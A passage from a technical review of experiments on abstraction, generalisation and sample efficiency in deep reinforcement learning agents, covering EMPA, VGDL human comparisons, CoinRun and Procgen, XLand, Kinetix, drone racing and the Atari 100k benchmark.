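The agent did slow down in one version, needing nearly twice as many steps when no two platforms or ladders looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so tends to treat similar-looking things alike. This is a basic kind of state abstraction, and the agent had it from the start. The result also makes the human data harder to interpret, because hiding visual similarity removes a piece of prior knowledge and also makes it harder for people to form a new concept by grouping ladders into a category.

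Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. In a small game with a robot and a princess, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### EMPA, an agent that infers rules

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built human-like knowledge into an agent called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). EMPA plays games written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which defines a game by its types of object, the effects of contact between them, and the conditions for winning and losing. The agent receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find the objects in an image.

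EMPA repeats four steps as it plays:

1. It considers possible sets of rules. Each set specifies how every type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game.
2. It scores each set by how well it predicts what has happened so far.
3. It looks for contacts it has not yet observed, such as the player touching a green block for the first time, and treats causing them as a goal.
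4. It simulates the game under the most probable rules and searches for actions that lead to a win or to an informative contact. The planner also gives credit for subgoals and for moving closer to a goal.

The scoring uses Bayes' rule. If θ is a set of rules, *s* the observed states and *a* the actions taken, then

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

EMPA starts with all sets of rules equally probable, so their relative probabilities depend only on what it observes. If a red square moves one step to the right three times in a row, the rule "moves steadily right" gives this a probability of 1. The rule "moves at random", with five equally likely options each time (four directions or staying put), gives it 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125. After three steps, EMPA therefore calculates that the first rule is 125 times as probable as the second.

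In a VGDL rule such as "X destroys Y on contact", X and Y can be any type of object, and the rule holds in every level of the game. Rules like this are close to what Shanahan and Mitchell think deep RL agents lack. But EMPA's designers supplied the list of possible movements and effects, and EMPA learns only which ones apply. That is still a lot to learn, since a game with ten types of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions.

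Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people per game. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between participants, so pictures gave nothing away. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

An agent that wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times more than one that wins two levels in 250,000 steps, which scores 0.0000032. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a version of DQN that overestimates action values less, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

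These ratios partly reflect how the deep RL agents explore. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, while Double DQN was still acting mostly at random at that stage, by design. When Tsividis and colleagues kept EMPA's rule language but replaced its targeted exploration with random actions, EMPA failed many games outright, at a rate comparable to Double DQN's. The rule language was therefore not enough without a good way to find evidence. The effects of the language and the exploration are hard to separate completely, because EMPA uses the language to decide which contacts would be informative.

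EMPA also has an advantage over people because its hypotheses are written in the same language as the games, so the true rules are nearly always among the candidates. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

### Reason to Play

The broadest comparison is *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which used recordings of 32 adults who had learned VGDL games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games, with nine levels per game and one minute per level. Later levels added new rules. In Bait, for example, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key and a door, but in some later levels has to make the key by pushing metal into a mould. The paper's total of twelve games counts the six games of each of two groups separately, but five were the same for both groups, so there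 were seven different games.

Botos and colleagues tested two deep RL agents trained from scratch, Double DQN and EfficientZero V2. The second learns a world model and uses it to search possible future actions. They also tested EMPA and eight reasoning models, five from the Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they act. They received each scene as text, with objects identified only by colour and position. Their weights did not change during play, but they could reread the history of the game and their own earlier reasoning.

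The main measure is the number of steps before a player first wins a level. Botos and colleagues compared each agent's distribution of these numbers with the human distribution by calculating the earth mover's distance on a logarithmic scale. One way to picture this is to line up both sets of times from shortest to longest and average the gaps between their logarithms:

$$D = \int_0^1 \left|\log Q_{\text{agent}}(u) - \log Q_{\text{human}}(u)\right| du$$

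Here Q(u) is the number of steps at position *u* in the line, so Q(0.5) is the median. If people take 50, 100 and 200 steps and an agent takes 500, 1,000 and 2,000, the agent takes ten times as many steps at every position, so the distance is ln 10, or about 2.3. A distance of 3.07 corresponds to a typical factor of about 22, and 0.28 to about 1.3.

| Player | Distance from people, first wins | Median steps per later win on the same level | Levels solved |
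|---|---|---|---|
| People | — | 32 | 75% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 189 | 28% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 40 | no figure in main text |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 64% |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11% to 65% |

The solve rates in the table are from the paper's main text. The appendix gives different rates: 47% for Double DQN, 54% for EMPA, 80% for EfficientZero and 50% to 87% for the reasoning models. These are averages across games and apparently leave out levels that a model never reached, which would inflate the rates of models that got stuck early. The appendix's 80% for EfficientZero and the main text's 28% for Double DQN therefore aren't comparable.

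The distance covers only the levels that a player won, so a small distance means that an agent's successes took about as long as people's, even if it succeeded less often. Qwen3.5-9B solved 11% of levels, yet its first wins were closer to the human distribution than EMPA's. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest of all but was not among the three models with the highest solve rates in the main text.

The one-minute limit on human players also makes the deep RL agents look somewhat further from people than they would if everyone had unlimited time. People never won about a quarter of the levels, so the slowest first wins are missing from the human distribution, whereas the agents could train for far longer.

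EfficientZero's result is the most informative for the abstraction argument. Its distance of 3.22 includes steps spent on three easier warm-up levels that the researchers designed for each game. The appendix reports medians that probably exclude this practice, and these are much closer to the human medians: EfficientZero needed 145 steps to a first win in Chase and 66 in Helper, while people needed 124 and 71. These medians cover only solved levels, and some levels took EfficientZero tens of thousands of steps. Even so, much of its inefficiency seems to come from early training that people don't need.

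Once EfficientZero had solved a level, it won again in a median of 40 steps, almost as few as people needed. The reasoning models took more steps to win again, although they had found their first wins at a pace closer to that of people. Some repeated their entire first winning route, including detours they had identified as unnecessary in their written reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and DeepSeek's models almost never did. Learning a game quickly and winning it in few steps are evidently separate abilities, and a network trained from scratch can acquire the second.

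Botos and colleagues tried to give the deep RL agents a fair chance. They fixed seven errors in the Double DQN code that Tomov and colleagues had used in an earlier study of the same recordings, including one that limited random exploration to two of the six available actions. They also gave the network a separate input channel for each type of object and tried 256 configurations per game for both deep RL agents. They chose the final configurations based on their rewards on the nine levels used in the comparison, so the agents also benefited from practice not included in the step counts.

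In a second comparison, based on the brain recordings, the reasoning models' internal activity predicted participants' brain activity about ten times as well as the deep RL agents' did, although the highest correlations were only about 0.1. For this test, the models processed scenes from the human games without reasoning or choosing actions. Adding hints or even the true rules to the prompt made little difference. The result therefore concerns how the models represent a scene and can't show whether they form concepts as people do.

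### Ten lives and a word of advice

*Language and Experience*, a social-learning study by Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), set a much tighter limit on experience in ten VGDL games with four levels each. Double DQN solved no level within ten lives, while the median participant solved nine of the ten games. An agent that infers rules much as EMPA does solved all ten.

The Double DQN result is unsurprising, since ten lives give it very little data. The study's comparison with an agent that knew the true rules from the start is more useful. That agent solved most games within its first life using the same kind of planning as the rule-inferring agent, so most of the difficulty lay in discovering the rules.

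People also learned faster when they could read advice from an earlier player, and the median number of attempts they needed fell from 4 to 2.25. Advice helped most where the rules were obscure or there were many dangers, and least in games that depended on quick reactions. In one game, a person and an agent who had read false advice that green blocks were dangerous avoided them for three whole episodes. A single message doesn't improve anyone's general ability to form concepts, so these effects show how much the speed of learning can depend on information alone.

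### Prior knowledge or abstraction?

Only the from-scratch agents in these studies start with no prior knowledge. People have experience with objects, EMPA has a hand-written set of possible rules, and the reasoning models have trained on enormous amounts of text. In the main experiment, the reasoning models' prompts also described how grid games work and gave hints about discovering rules. Testing what causes the difference by counting only the steps taken in the new game, as in the weak transfer setting, is therefore unfair to the from-scratch agents, because they have no earlier practice to leave out.

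Dubey and colleagues provide the best evidence that prior knowledge matters, because they changed how useful it was and measured the effect. Prior knowledge also helps to explain why people's lead over agents varies between games. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had 20 people play each of eight games for 100 seconds and measured how much training deep RL agents needed to match their average score. PPO took about 1 million steps in Flappy Bird, a game of timing. In CoinRun, only IMPALA reached the human average, and it needed 81 million steps. Neither algorithm reached the human average in two other games. The pattern fits the idea that prior knowledge helps people less where quick reactions matter most, but eight games are too few to establish it, and the researchers did not tune the agents for each game.

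But knowledge alone is not enough. Colas and colleagues tested an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B, an older language model. It was trained on far more text about the world than any participant had read, yet it solved no level in seven of the ten games. Botos and colleagues ran a more controlled test by switching off written reasoning in their eight models. The solve rate fell from 65% to 18% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 55% to 19% for the largest Qwen model. The models had the same weights, and so the same stored knowledge, in both conditions, but with reasoning off they could no longer work out and revise ideas about the game in writing.

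DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning from a Zelda run without hints about the game gives some idea of what was lost. The reasoning began with the question of which coloured object the model controlled. The model chose "up" and, when the dark blue object moved up, identified it as the player. After its first win, it inferred that it had to carry the orange object to the green one. This closely resembles forming a rule and applying it. But written reasoning also helps with planning routes and tracking positions, so the drop in solve rates can't be attributed to abstraction alone.

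Prior knowledge and abstraction are difficult to separate as explanations because much of what people know is already abstract. For example, "things that look alike behave alike" is prior knowledge, but it is also a rule that applies to unfamiliar objects. Shanahan and Mitchell's claim is about the ability to form abstractions, whereas comparisons with people mostly show that agents trained from scratch don't have them at the start of a game, which is true by design. EMPA shows that supplying suitable abstractions can largely close the gap with human players, but it doesn't form those abstractions either.

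Games that break the usual assumptions would make the comparison more even. In the VGDL games, objects of one type always behave alike, and no rule is reversed. Botos and colleagues recommend adding games in which a safe object becomes deadly. If people lost most of their lead in such games, that would suggest the lead depended on assumptions that happened to be right. Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 and *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) also put people and agents in unfamiliar games. In *Learn2Play Bench*, 21 to 30 people per game used the same interface as the agents.

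The strongest evidence of weak abstraction in these studies comes from within a single game, where everyday knowledge matters less. In Butterflies, the player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. Tsividis and colleagues found that Double DQN could win the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but failed to win the fifth within a million. The rules had not changed, and the obstacles differed only slightly in shape. By then the agent had plenty of experience catching butterflies, so a lack of prior knowledge is a poor explanation. It may have learned routes instead of a general way to chase butterflies, or it may have stopped exploring enough to find a new route.

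## Experiments that vary the training environment

Double DQN might have failed on the fifth level of Butterflies because it trained on only four levels. To test such explanations, researchers keep the network and learning algorithm fixed, vary the agent's training experience, and measure its performance in situations it did not see in training. If the agent generalises after varied training but not after narrow training, then the network can represent a suitable policy and the algorithm can find it.

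Such a result has two possible explanations. The abstraction explanation is that variety makes an ordinary network learn a general rule, because one rule that fits thousands of cases is easier to learn than a separate habit for each. The coverage explanation is that varied training includes so many of the possible cases that every test case closely resembles one of them, so the agent never needs a general rule.

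### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun to measure how the number of training levels affects generalisation. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so a larger set meant less training on each level. The agent with the unlimited supply encountered about 2 million levels. Over the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would have played each one about 20,000 times.

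They ran the experiment with DQN's small image network and with the larger one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, training levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
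| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 levels, both agents had nearly perfect scores in training but failed a third of the new levels. The gap between training and new levels fell below two percentage points at 4,000 levels for IMPALA's network and at 16,000 for DQN's. The narrow-data explanation predicts this, but the amount of data can't be the only cause, because the two networks generalised differently from the same levels. With 2,000 levels, DQN's network was 14 points below its own score with unlimited levels, while IMPALA's was only 7 points below. Some changes to training also helped without extra levels, as LEEP did in Procgen. With 500 levels, for example, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones raised its score on new levels.

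Other games needed more variety. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only a small patch of the maze around it, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes completed 92% of those and 68% of new ones. It took 64,000 training mazes to reduce the gap to about one percentage point.

In CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent has to explore a larger level for scattered coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. An agent that learned each level separately should have kept getting worse as levels were added, since it had less time for each. The rise means that practice on some levels was improving play on others. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the mixture of easy and hard levels acts as a curriculum, so that a larger set gives the agent more chances to learn skills that work across levels.

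In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 16 Procgen games, with training sets of up to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score again rose once the set was large enough.

They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent moved on only when it succeeded. Most agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with levels in a random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

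All these tests use the mildest kind of novelty. Varied training also teaches an agent only about the things that vary, which is why CoinRun agents could master new layouts and still run past a coin that had been moved.

### Familiar words in new combinations

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent on new combinations of familiar elements. The agent has one network for images, one for the words of an instruction, and a third that combines their outputs and serves as memory. All three are standard types, and none has a special mechanism for binding a word to an object.

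The agent moves around a simulated 3D room and receives instructions such as "find a toothbrush" or "lift a helicopter". In one experiment it learned to find 43 kinds of object but to lift only 31 of them. When told to lift the other 12, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder experiment, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place with over 90% accuracy.

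The agent could follow the rule "put X on the bed" when X was an object it had never put anywhere before, which is some evidence against the view that ordinary deep RL can't bind variables. However, the agent had already practised lifting every test object, and an object's shape makes little difference to how the simulated agent lifts it.

Negation was much harder. The room contained two objects, and "find a not box" meant going to the one that wasn't a box. The agent learned to find every object by name but practised negation with only some of the names. Hill and colleagues then tested negation with the remaining names.

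| Names practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

An agent that guessed would be right half the time. After practice with six names, the agent went to the forbidden object more often than to the correct one, so its errors came from a wrong rule and not just from ignorance. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a list of the other training objects. Such a list would explain its perfect training score but would not help with "not teddy". The agent had learned to find a teddy, so it may have responded to the word "teddy" by going to the teddy.

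An agent that ignored "not" in 20% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 0.40. One that applied "not" correctly in 56% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 0.78. So even after 100 names, the agents appear to have learned a rule that works for some names or on some occasions, rather than one that works for any name. It is also hard to attribute the improvement to practice with negation alone, because the agents that negated more names had also learned to find more objects.

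### The same task from another viewpoint

Hill and colleagues then kept the logic of a task the same and changed how the agent saw it. In the putting task, the agent learned to put three objects on a bed and to lift seven others, and was tested on putting those seven on the bed. One version took place in a 9 by 9 grid seen from above, and another in the 3D room. A third used the same grid but showed only the 5 by 5 area around the agent, so the view scrolled as it moved. Each condition had five agents.

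| View | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the seven held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid seen from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The centred view made the task harder to learn but accounted for most of the 3D room's advantage. It also hid part of the grid, which might have forced the agent to use its memory better. To check whether this explained the benefit, Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view until the whole grid was always visible. Accuracy was 0.64, so the benefit came from centring.

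This is probably because the agent always appears in the same place in its own view. If an object is two squares to the agent's left, the pair can occupy 63 positions on the grid, and each gives a different image when seen from above. In the centred view, all 63 look much the same apart from any walls in sight. Centring is a simple form of state abstraction because it merges states that differ only in absolute position. The experiment therefore supports the abstraction diagnosis as well as the importance of the environment, since centring improved generalisation by doing some of the abstracting for the agent.

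Another comparison used instructions like "find a red ball" with new pairings of colour and shape. A network trained to pick the left or right object from a single still image was correct on 80% of new pairings. An agent with nearly the same network, which learned by walking up to the objects, was correct on all of them. As it moved, the agent saw each object from many distances and angles within a single episode. This comparison is less controlled than the grid experiment, because the still-image network learned from correct answers instead of rewards and was slightly less accurate in training.

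### Very large sets of tasks

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind varied the goal of the game as well as the level. They used XLand, a simulated 3D world with movable objects and up to three players. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of opponents or partners. Goals are built from simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid", joined by "and", "or" and "not". If each goal has three alternatives, and each alternative combines three relations, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

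The agent trained on 700,000 games. The test set paired 1,678 new combinations of landscape and game with seven kinds of co-player, giving 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. This standard is easy to meet, because a single rewarded moment in a two-minute game is enough. By a stricter measure, the agent's median score was 112% of the score of the best mixture of previously trained agents.

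Varied tasks were not enough by themselves. When the researchers drew tasks at random instead of choosing ones of suitable difficulty, performance fell by about 65%. The agent also had a network designed around the structure of XLand's goals, and it learned partly by imitating earlier agents. XLand therefore shows what varied training can achieve when combined with these methods, but it does not isolate the effect of variety.

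The agent had mixed results in situations that never arose in training. Every training landscape had ramps to its upper floors. In one handmade task without a ramp, the agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze it in place with a gadget and walked up. This could be tool use, or the agent may throw objects about whenever it is stuck and have reacted quickly when one happened to land in a useful place. In another task, the agent had to build a bridge over a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. It had behaved as if it could escape from anywhere, which was true in every training landscape.

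DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended this work in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its version of XLand has over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and adds rules for how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might be replaced by a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experimenting. It gets several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between attempts while its weights stay fixed.

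On held-out tasks with unfamiliar rules, the agent experimented, found a solution and refined it within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. The size and complexity of the training task set, the choice of tasks during training and the type of memory all affected how well it adapted. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network could not adapt.

This result also supports the explanation that the training objective is at fault. The DQN in the clothing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues repeated its wrong guesses because training had never rewarded it for changing its guess. In the newer XLand, an agent that uses its first attempts to gather information gets more reward on later ones, so training rewards good behaviour under uncertainty. The new rules are also new combinations of objects and relations from a fixed vocabulary.

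*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) also varied the agent's body. It generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, but the controllable parts may form a car, a walking robot or a random contraption. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 5 billion steps on puzzles from a supply of tens of millions. Most random puzzles are trivial or impossible, so the training program selected those with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on the puzzle. This value is highest when the agent solves the puzzle half the time.

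The test used 74 puzzles designed by people. The agent solved most of the small ones and some of the medium-sized ones without further training, but its progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. Training it further on a large puzzle usually worked much better than training a new agent from scratch. In one puzzle, a car has to back away from its goal to get a run-up for a jump. An agent trained only on that puzzle never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent reached it in about 5% of its first attempts, which gave it enough reward to learn from, and it soon became reliable. Matthews and colleagues saw this pattern in only 2 of the 74 puzzles, but it suggests that broad experience can help by solving an exploration problem, whether or not the agent has formed a concept of a run-up.

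The handmade puzzles lie within the training distribution in the sense that the generator could have produced any of them. But the space of puzzles is so large that the agent almost certainly never met these particular ones in training. Judging how new they were would require comparing each with the most similar training puzzle. The agent also receives a list of shapes and their properties instead of an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise objects.

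### Racing drones on unseen tracks

A similar method has worked on physical drones. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (June 2026) trained a drone in simulation to fly through gates on 96 tracks in parallel. When the drone's reward on a track stopped changing, the program was likely to replace that track with a new one, and it made about 3,000 replacements. They tested the policy in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, nine designed by people and 31 from the training generator, with 25 flights on each.

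| Policy | Success on unseen tracks |
|---|---|
| Varied tracks, with positions and speeds as input | 69.8% |
| Varied tracks, with camera images and some motion data as input | 60.8% |
| Earlier method that adapts the training tracks | 2.4% |
| Trained on a single track | 0.0% |

The policy that used positions and speeds also flew a real drone around four of the human-designed tracks without crashing. In simulation, it was about 15% slower on those tracks than policies trained specifically for each one.

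Policies trained on one track had apparently memorised a single flight path. Green and colleagues added a gate to a track at a point the drone already flew through, so the drone didn't need to change course. It passed through the new gate and then crashed. On an unfamiliar track, another policy turned the wrong way after the first gate, in the direction its training track had required.

The kind of track affected the overall score more than the number of tracks did. Replacing tracks during training raised the score by about 10% compared with keeping the same set throughout, while placing gates at random instead of along a smooth curve halved the score.

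These results fit the coverage reading, because the policy sees only the next two gates, measured from its own position. If the training tracks had six to eight gates each, like the test tracks, 96 tracks would contain roughly 600 to 800 transitions from one gate to the next. An unseen track could then be a new sequence of familiar turns. Green and colleagues have not tested moving gates, new obstacles or tracks of a different type.

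### Coverage or abstraction

The two readings are hard to separate because how familiar a case is depends on how the agent represents it. The 63 grid positions are 63 cases for an agent that sees the grid from above, but roughly one case for an agent whose view is centred on itself. Good abstraction makes new cases familiar, so the agent needs less training to cover the range of cases.

When new levels come from the same generator as the training levels, the training levels' coverage is enough to explain an agent's success. CoinRun builds its levels from sections of varying length and height, so a few thousand levels probably contain most of the jumps an agent will ever face. Success on new levels shows that the agent reuses what it learned about a jump in another level, which takes some state abstraction but no analogy.

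The agent's success with new combinations of actions and objects supports the abstraction explanation. An agent trained to find a helicopter and lift a pencil has never practised lifting a helicopter, so to lift one it must have learned something about lifting that doesn't depend on the object. Hill and colleagues concede that one can always describe such generalisation as interpolation between known cases, but they point out that the test instructions differed in kind from the training ones. The negation results show that standard networks don't always learn a general rule, and that the same design does better with more varied experience.

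There is little evidence from new kinds of situation, and it tends to support the coverage explanation. The XLand agent's fall into the chasm resembles the CoinRun agent's failure to seek the coin, because in both cases training had never varied the feature that mattered. The XLand agent did better when Stooke and colleagues changed its goal halfway through an episode, which had never happened in training. It scored almost as well as when it started with the new goal. But the agent receives its goal as an input at every step, so it could have coped by following the current one.

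Kinetix would allow a sharper test, because experimenters control which parts each puzzle contains. They could train an agent on millions of puzzles with motors and millions with thrusters, but none with both, and then test it on puzzles that combine them. Training coverage could not easily explain success, and failure after so much practice with each part would be better evidence of weak abstraction than any result from CoinRun.

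Even where varied training closes the generalisation gap, it does little to improve sample efficiency. The Kinetix agent needed 5 billion steps of practice before it could learn individual puzzles with less training, and this counts as a saving only in the weak transfer setting, which leaves out the earlier practice. Shanahan and Mitchell could reply that needing 10,000 levels to play an arcade game is a symptom of weak abstraction, since a learner that saw what the levels had in common would need far fewer. The difference between the two CoinRun networks gives this some support, because the number of levels needed depended on the learner as well as the game. But an agent trained from scratch also has to learn from those levels that things which look alike behave alike, which the players studied by Dubey and colleagues already knew.

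## Experiments that change the learning algorithm

The two CoinRun networks needed different numbers of levels, so the learner matters as well as the training data. Researchers have explored this further by keeping the games fixed and changing how agents learn. Most of these changes add no objects, relations or concepts. If such a change removes a shortcoming, weak abstraction is probably not its main cause, unless the change introduced abstraction indirectly.

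### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of sample efficiency is the Atari 100k benchmark, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced along with an agent called SimPLe. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games and starts with an untrained network for each game. At the usual four frames per decision, this is 111 minutes of play. The professional tester whose scores serve as the human reference also had about two hours to practise. The 26 games need relatively little exploration. In *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation*, Long, Blair and van Hoof (2022) attribute the choice of these games partly to the amount of computation SimPLe needs.

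EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), was the first agent to pass the human reference within this limit. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent called BBF that did so without planning ahead in a learned model. The table combines figures from both papers. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of all runs, ranked by score, so a few extreme scores can't dominate it.

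| Agent | Main idea | Median game | Interquartile mean | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Practises inside its own video predictions | 0.14 | — | 2 |
| SPR | Predicts its own encoding of later frames | 0.40 | 0.34 | 6 |
| EfficientZero | Plans with a learned model | 1.09 | 1.02 | 14 |
| SR-SPR | SPR with periodic resets | 0.69 | 0.63 | 9 |
| BBF | SR-SPR with a larger network | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |

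BBF beat the human reference on the interquartile mean but not in the median game, and its results varied widely between games. In Breakout, its lead over random play was almost 13 times the human lead. In Private Eye, it scored 41 points, compared with 69,571 for the human reference. In Frostbite, Lake and colleagues' main example, BBF's lead over random play was 54% of the human lead, and EfficientZero's was only 5%.

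An agent can also pass the human reference while learning more slowly than a person. The benchmark compares scores after two hours, but people often grasp a new game within minutes. An agent can make up for a slow start with precise timing, as EfficientZero probably did in Breakout, where it scored 414 against a human reference of 30.5.

### What raised the scores

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, which turns the screen into a hidden state, predicts how that state would change after each action, and searches through the predictions for a good move. With two hours of data, MuZero's median score was 0.23. Its model learns from rewards, value estimates and search results, which provide little information per step. EfficientZero also compares each predicted hidden state with the one it computes from the actual next frame, which adds hundreds of numbers to learn from per step. When Ye and colleagues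 removed this comparison, EfficientZero's median score fell from 1.09 to 0.34.

Two other changes had smaller effects. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball but hard to tell exactly which frame the point will be lost on. Without this change, the median was 0.55. For stored games that came from older, weaker policies, EfficientZero also uses a shorter stretch of rewards and estimates the rest with a new search. Without this correction, the median was 0.84.

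BBF is closer to DQN. It uses a 15-layer image network with each layer four times the usual width, and it makes eight updates per decision, whereas DQN makes one update every four decisions. With so little data, a large network and frequent updates would normally lead to overfitting. To counter this, after every 40,000 updates BBF gives the final layers new random weights and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random weights. It also uses weight decay, which keeps weights small. After each reset, the number of steps of actual rewards in its training targets falls from ten to three, while the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997.

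Schwarzer and colleagues removed these components one at a time. BBF performed worse without the resets, the weight decay, the changing number of reward steps, or SPR's objective of predicting later encodings. A larger network was not enough by itself, since SR-SPR got worse as its network grew. They also tested BBF on 29 harder Atari games outside the benchmark, where its components generally helped even more. The method was therefore probably not tuned too closely to the original 26 games. This result isn't evidence of transfer, because BBF learned every game with a new network.

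Agents can make some progress on the benchmark without learning a representation. Long and colleagues built NAIT, which compresses the screen with a fixed formula that keeps broad shapes and drops fine detail. To estimate the value of an action, it averages the results that followed the most similar screens in its memory. Its median score was 0.31, about twice that of SimPLe and higher than that of several agents with learned representations. Some of the early progress on the benchmark therefore required no abstraction beyond recognising that two screens look similar.

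### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress on the benchmark has been slower since then. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2, the 2024 successor to EfficientZero, as the record holder. Codesota's *Atari 2600* leaderboard lists EfficientZero V2's median score as 1.29 and its mean as 2.43. *Simulus* (2025), which also learns a world model, reached a mean of 1.65, compared with 1.12 for DreamerV3, a widely used agent of the same kind. Network design can still make a large difference on other Atari tests. *Hadamax Encoding* reports an 80% improvement across 57 games from changing only an agent's image encoder.

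In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five BBF networks and averaged their value estimates. To save computing time, they made two updates per decision instead of eight.

| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| One much wider BBF network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
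| Five BBF networks | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

The extra parameters helped only when they formed separate networks, whose errors could partly cancel out. This suggests that noisy value estimates are one cause of low sample efficiency. The evidence is modest, because the five networks beat a single BBF in only 15 of the 26 games, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for the wider network.

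### Networks that stop learning

Resets help because early training can damage a network. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. The paper demonstrates this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. Another collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued normally. After almost a million more steps, the second agent still had not recovered.

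A related problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network loses the capacity to learn from new data. Nikishin and colleagues trained a robot agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same design but fresh random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it. The comparison doesn't identify what went wrong inside the first agent's network. The new agent also had a large store of experience from the start, whereas the first agent began training on only a handful of early steps.

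Resetting part of an agent's network during training gives some of the same benefit, because it erases what that part has learned but keeps the stored experience. On Atari 100k, resetting only SPR's final layer every 20,000 steps raised the interquartile mean score from 0.38 to 0.48, with SPR tuned separately with and without resets. On simulated robot tasks, resets raised the interquartile mean return from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another.

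A reset gives the agent no concepts or knowledge about the game, so these gains are strong evidence that faulty optimisation causes some of the low sample efficiency. In SPR, the reset left the layers that encode the screen untouched, so poor encoding cannot explain the gain. But BBF did better when its resets disturbed the encoding layers more strongly. Early training can apparently distort the representation too, so poor abstraction may itself result from poor optimisation.

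### Separating the value from the policy

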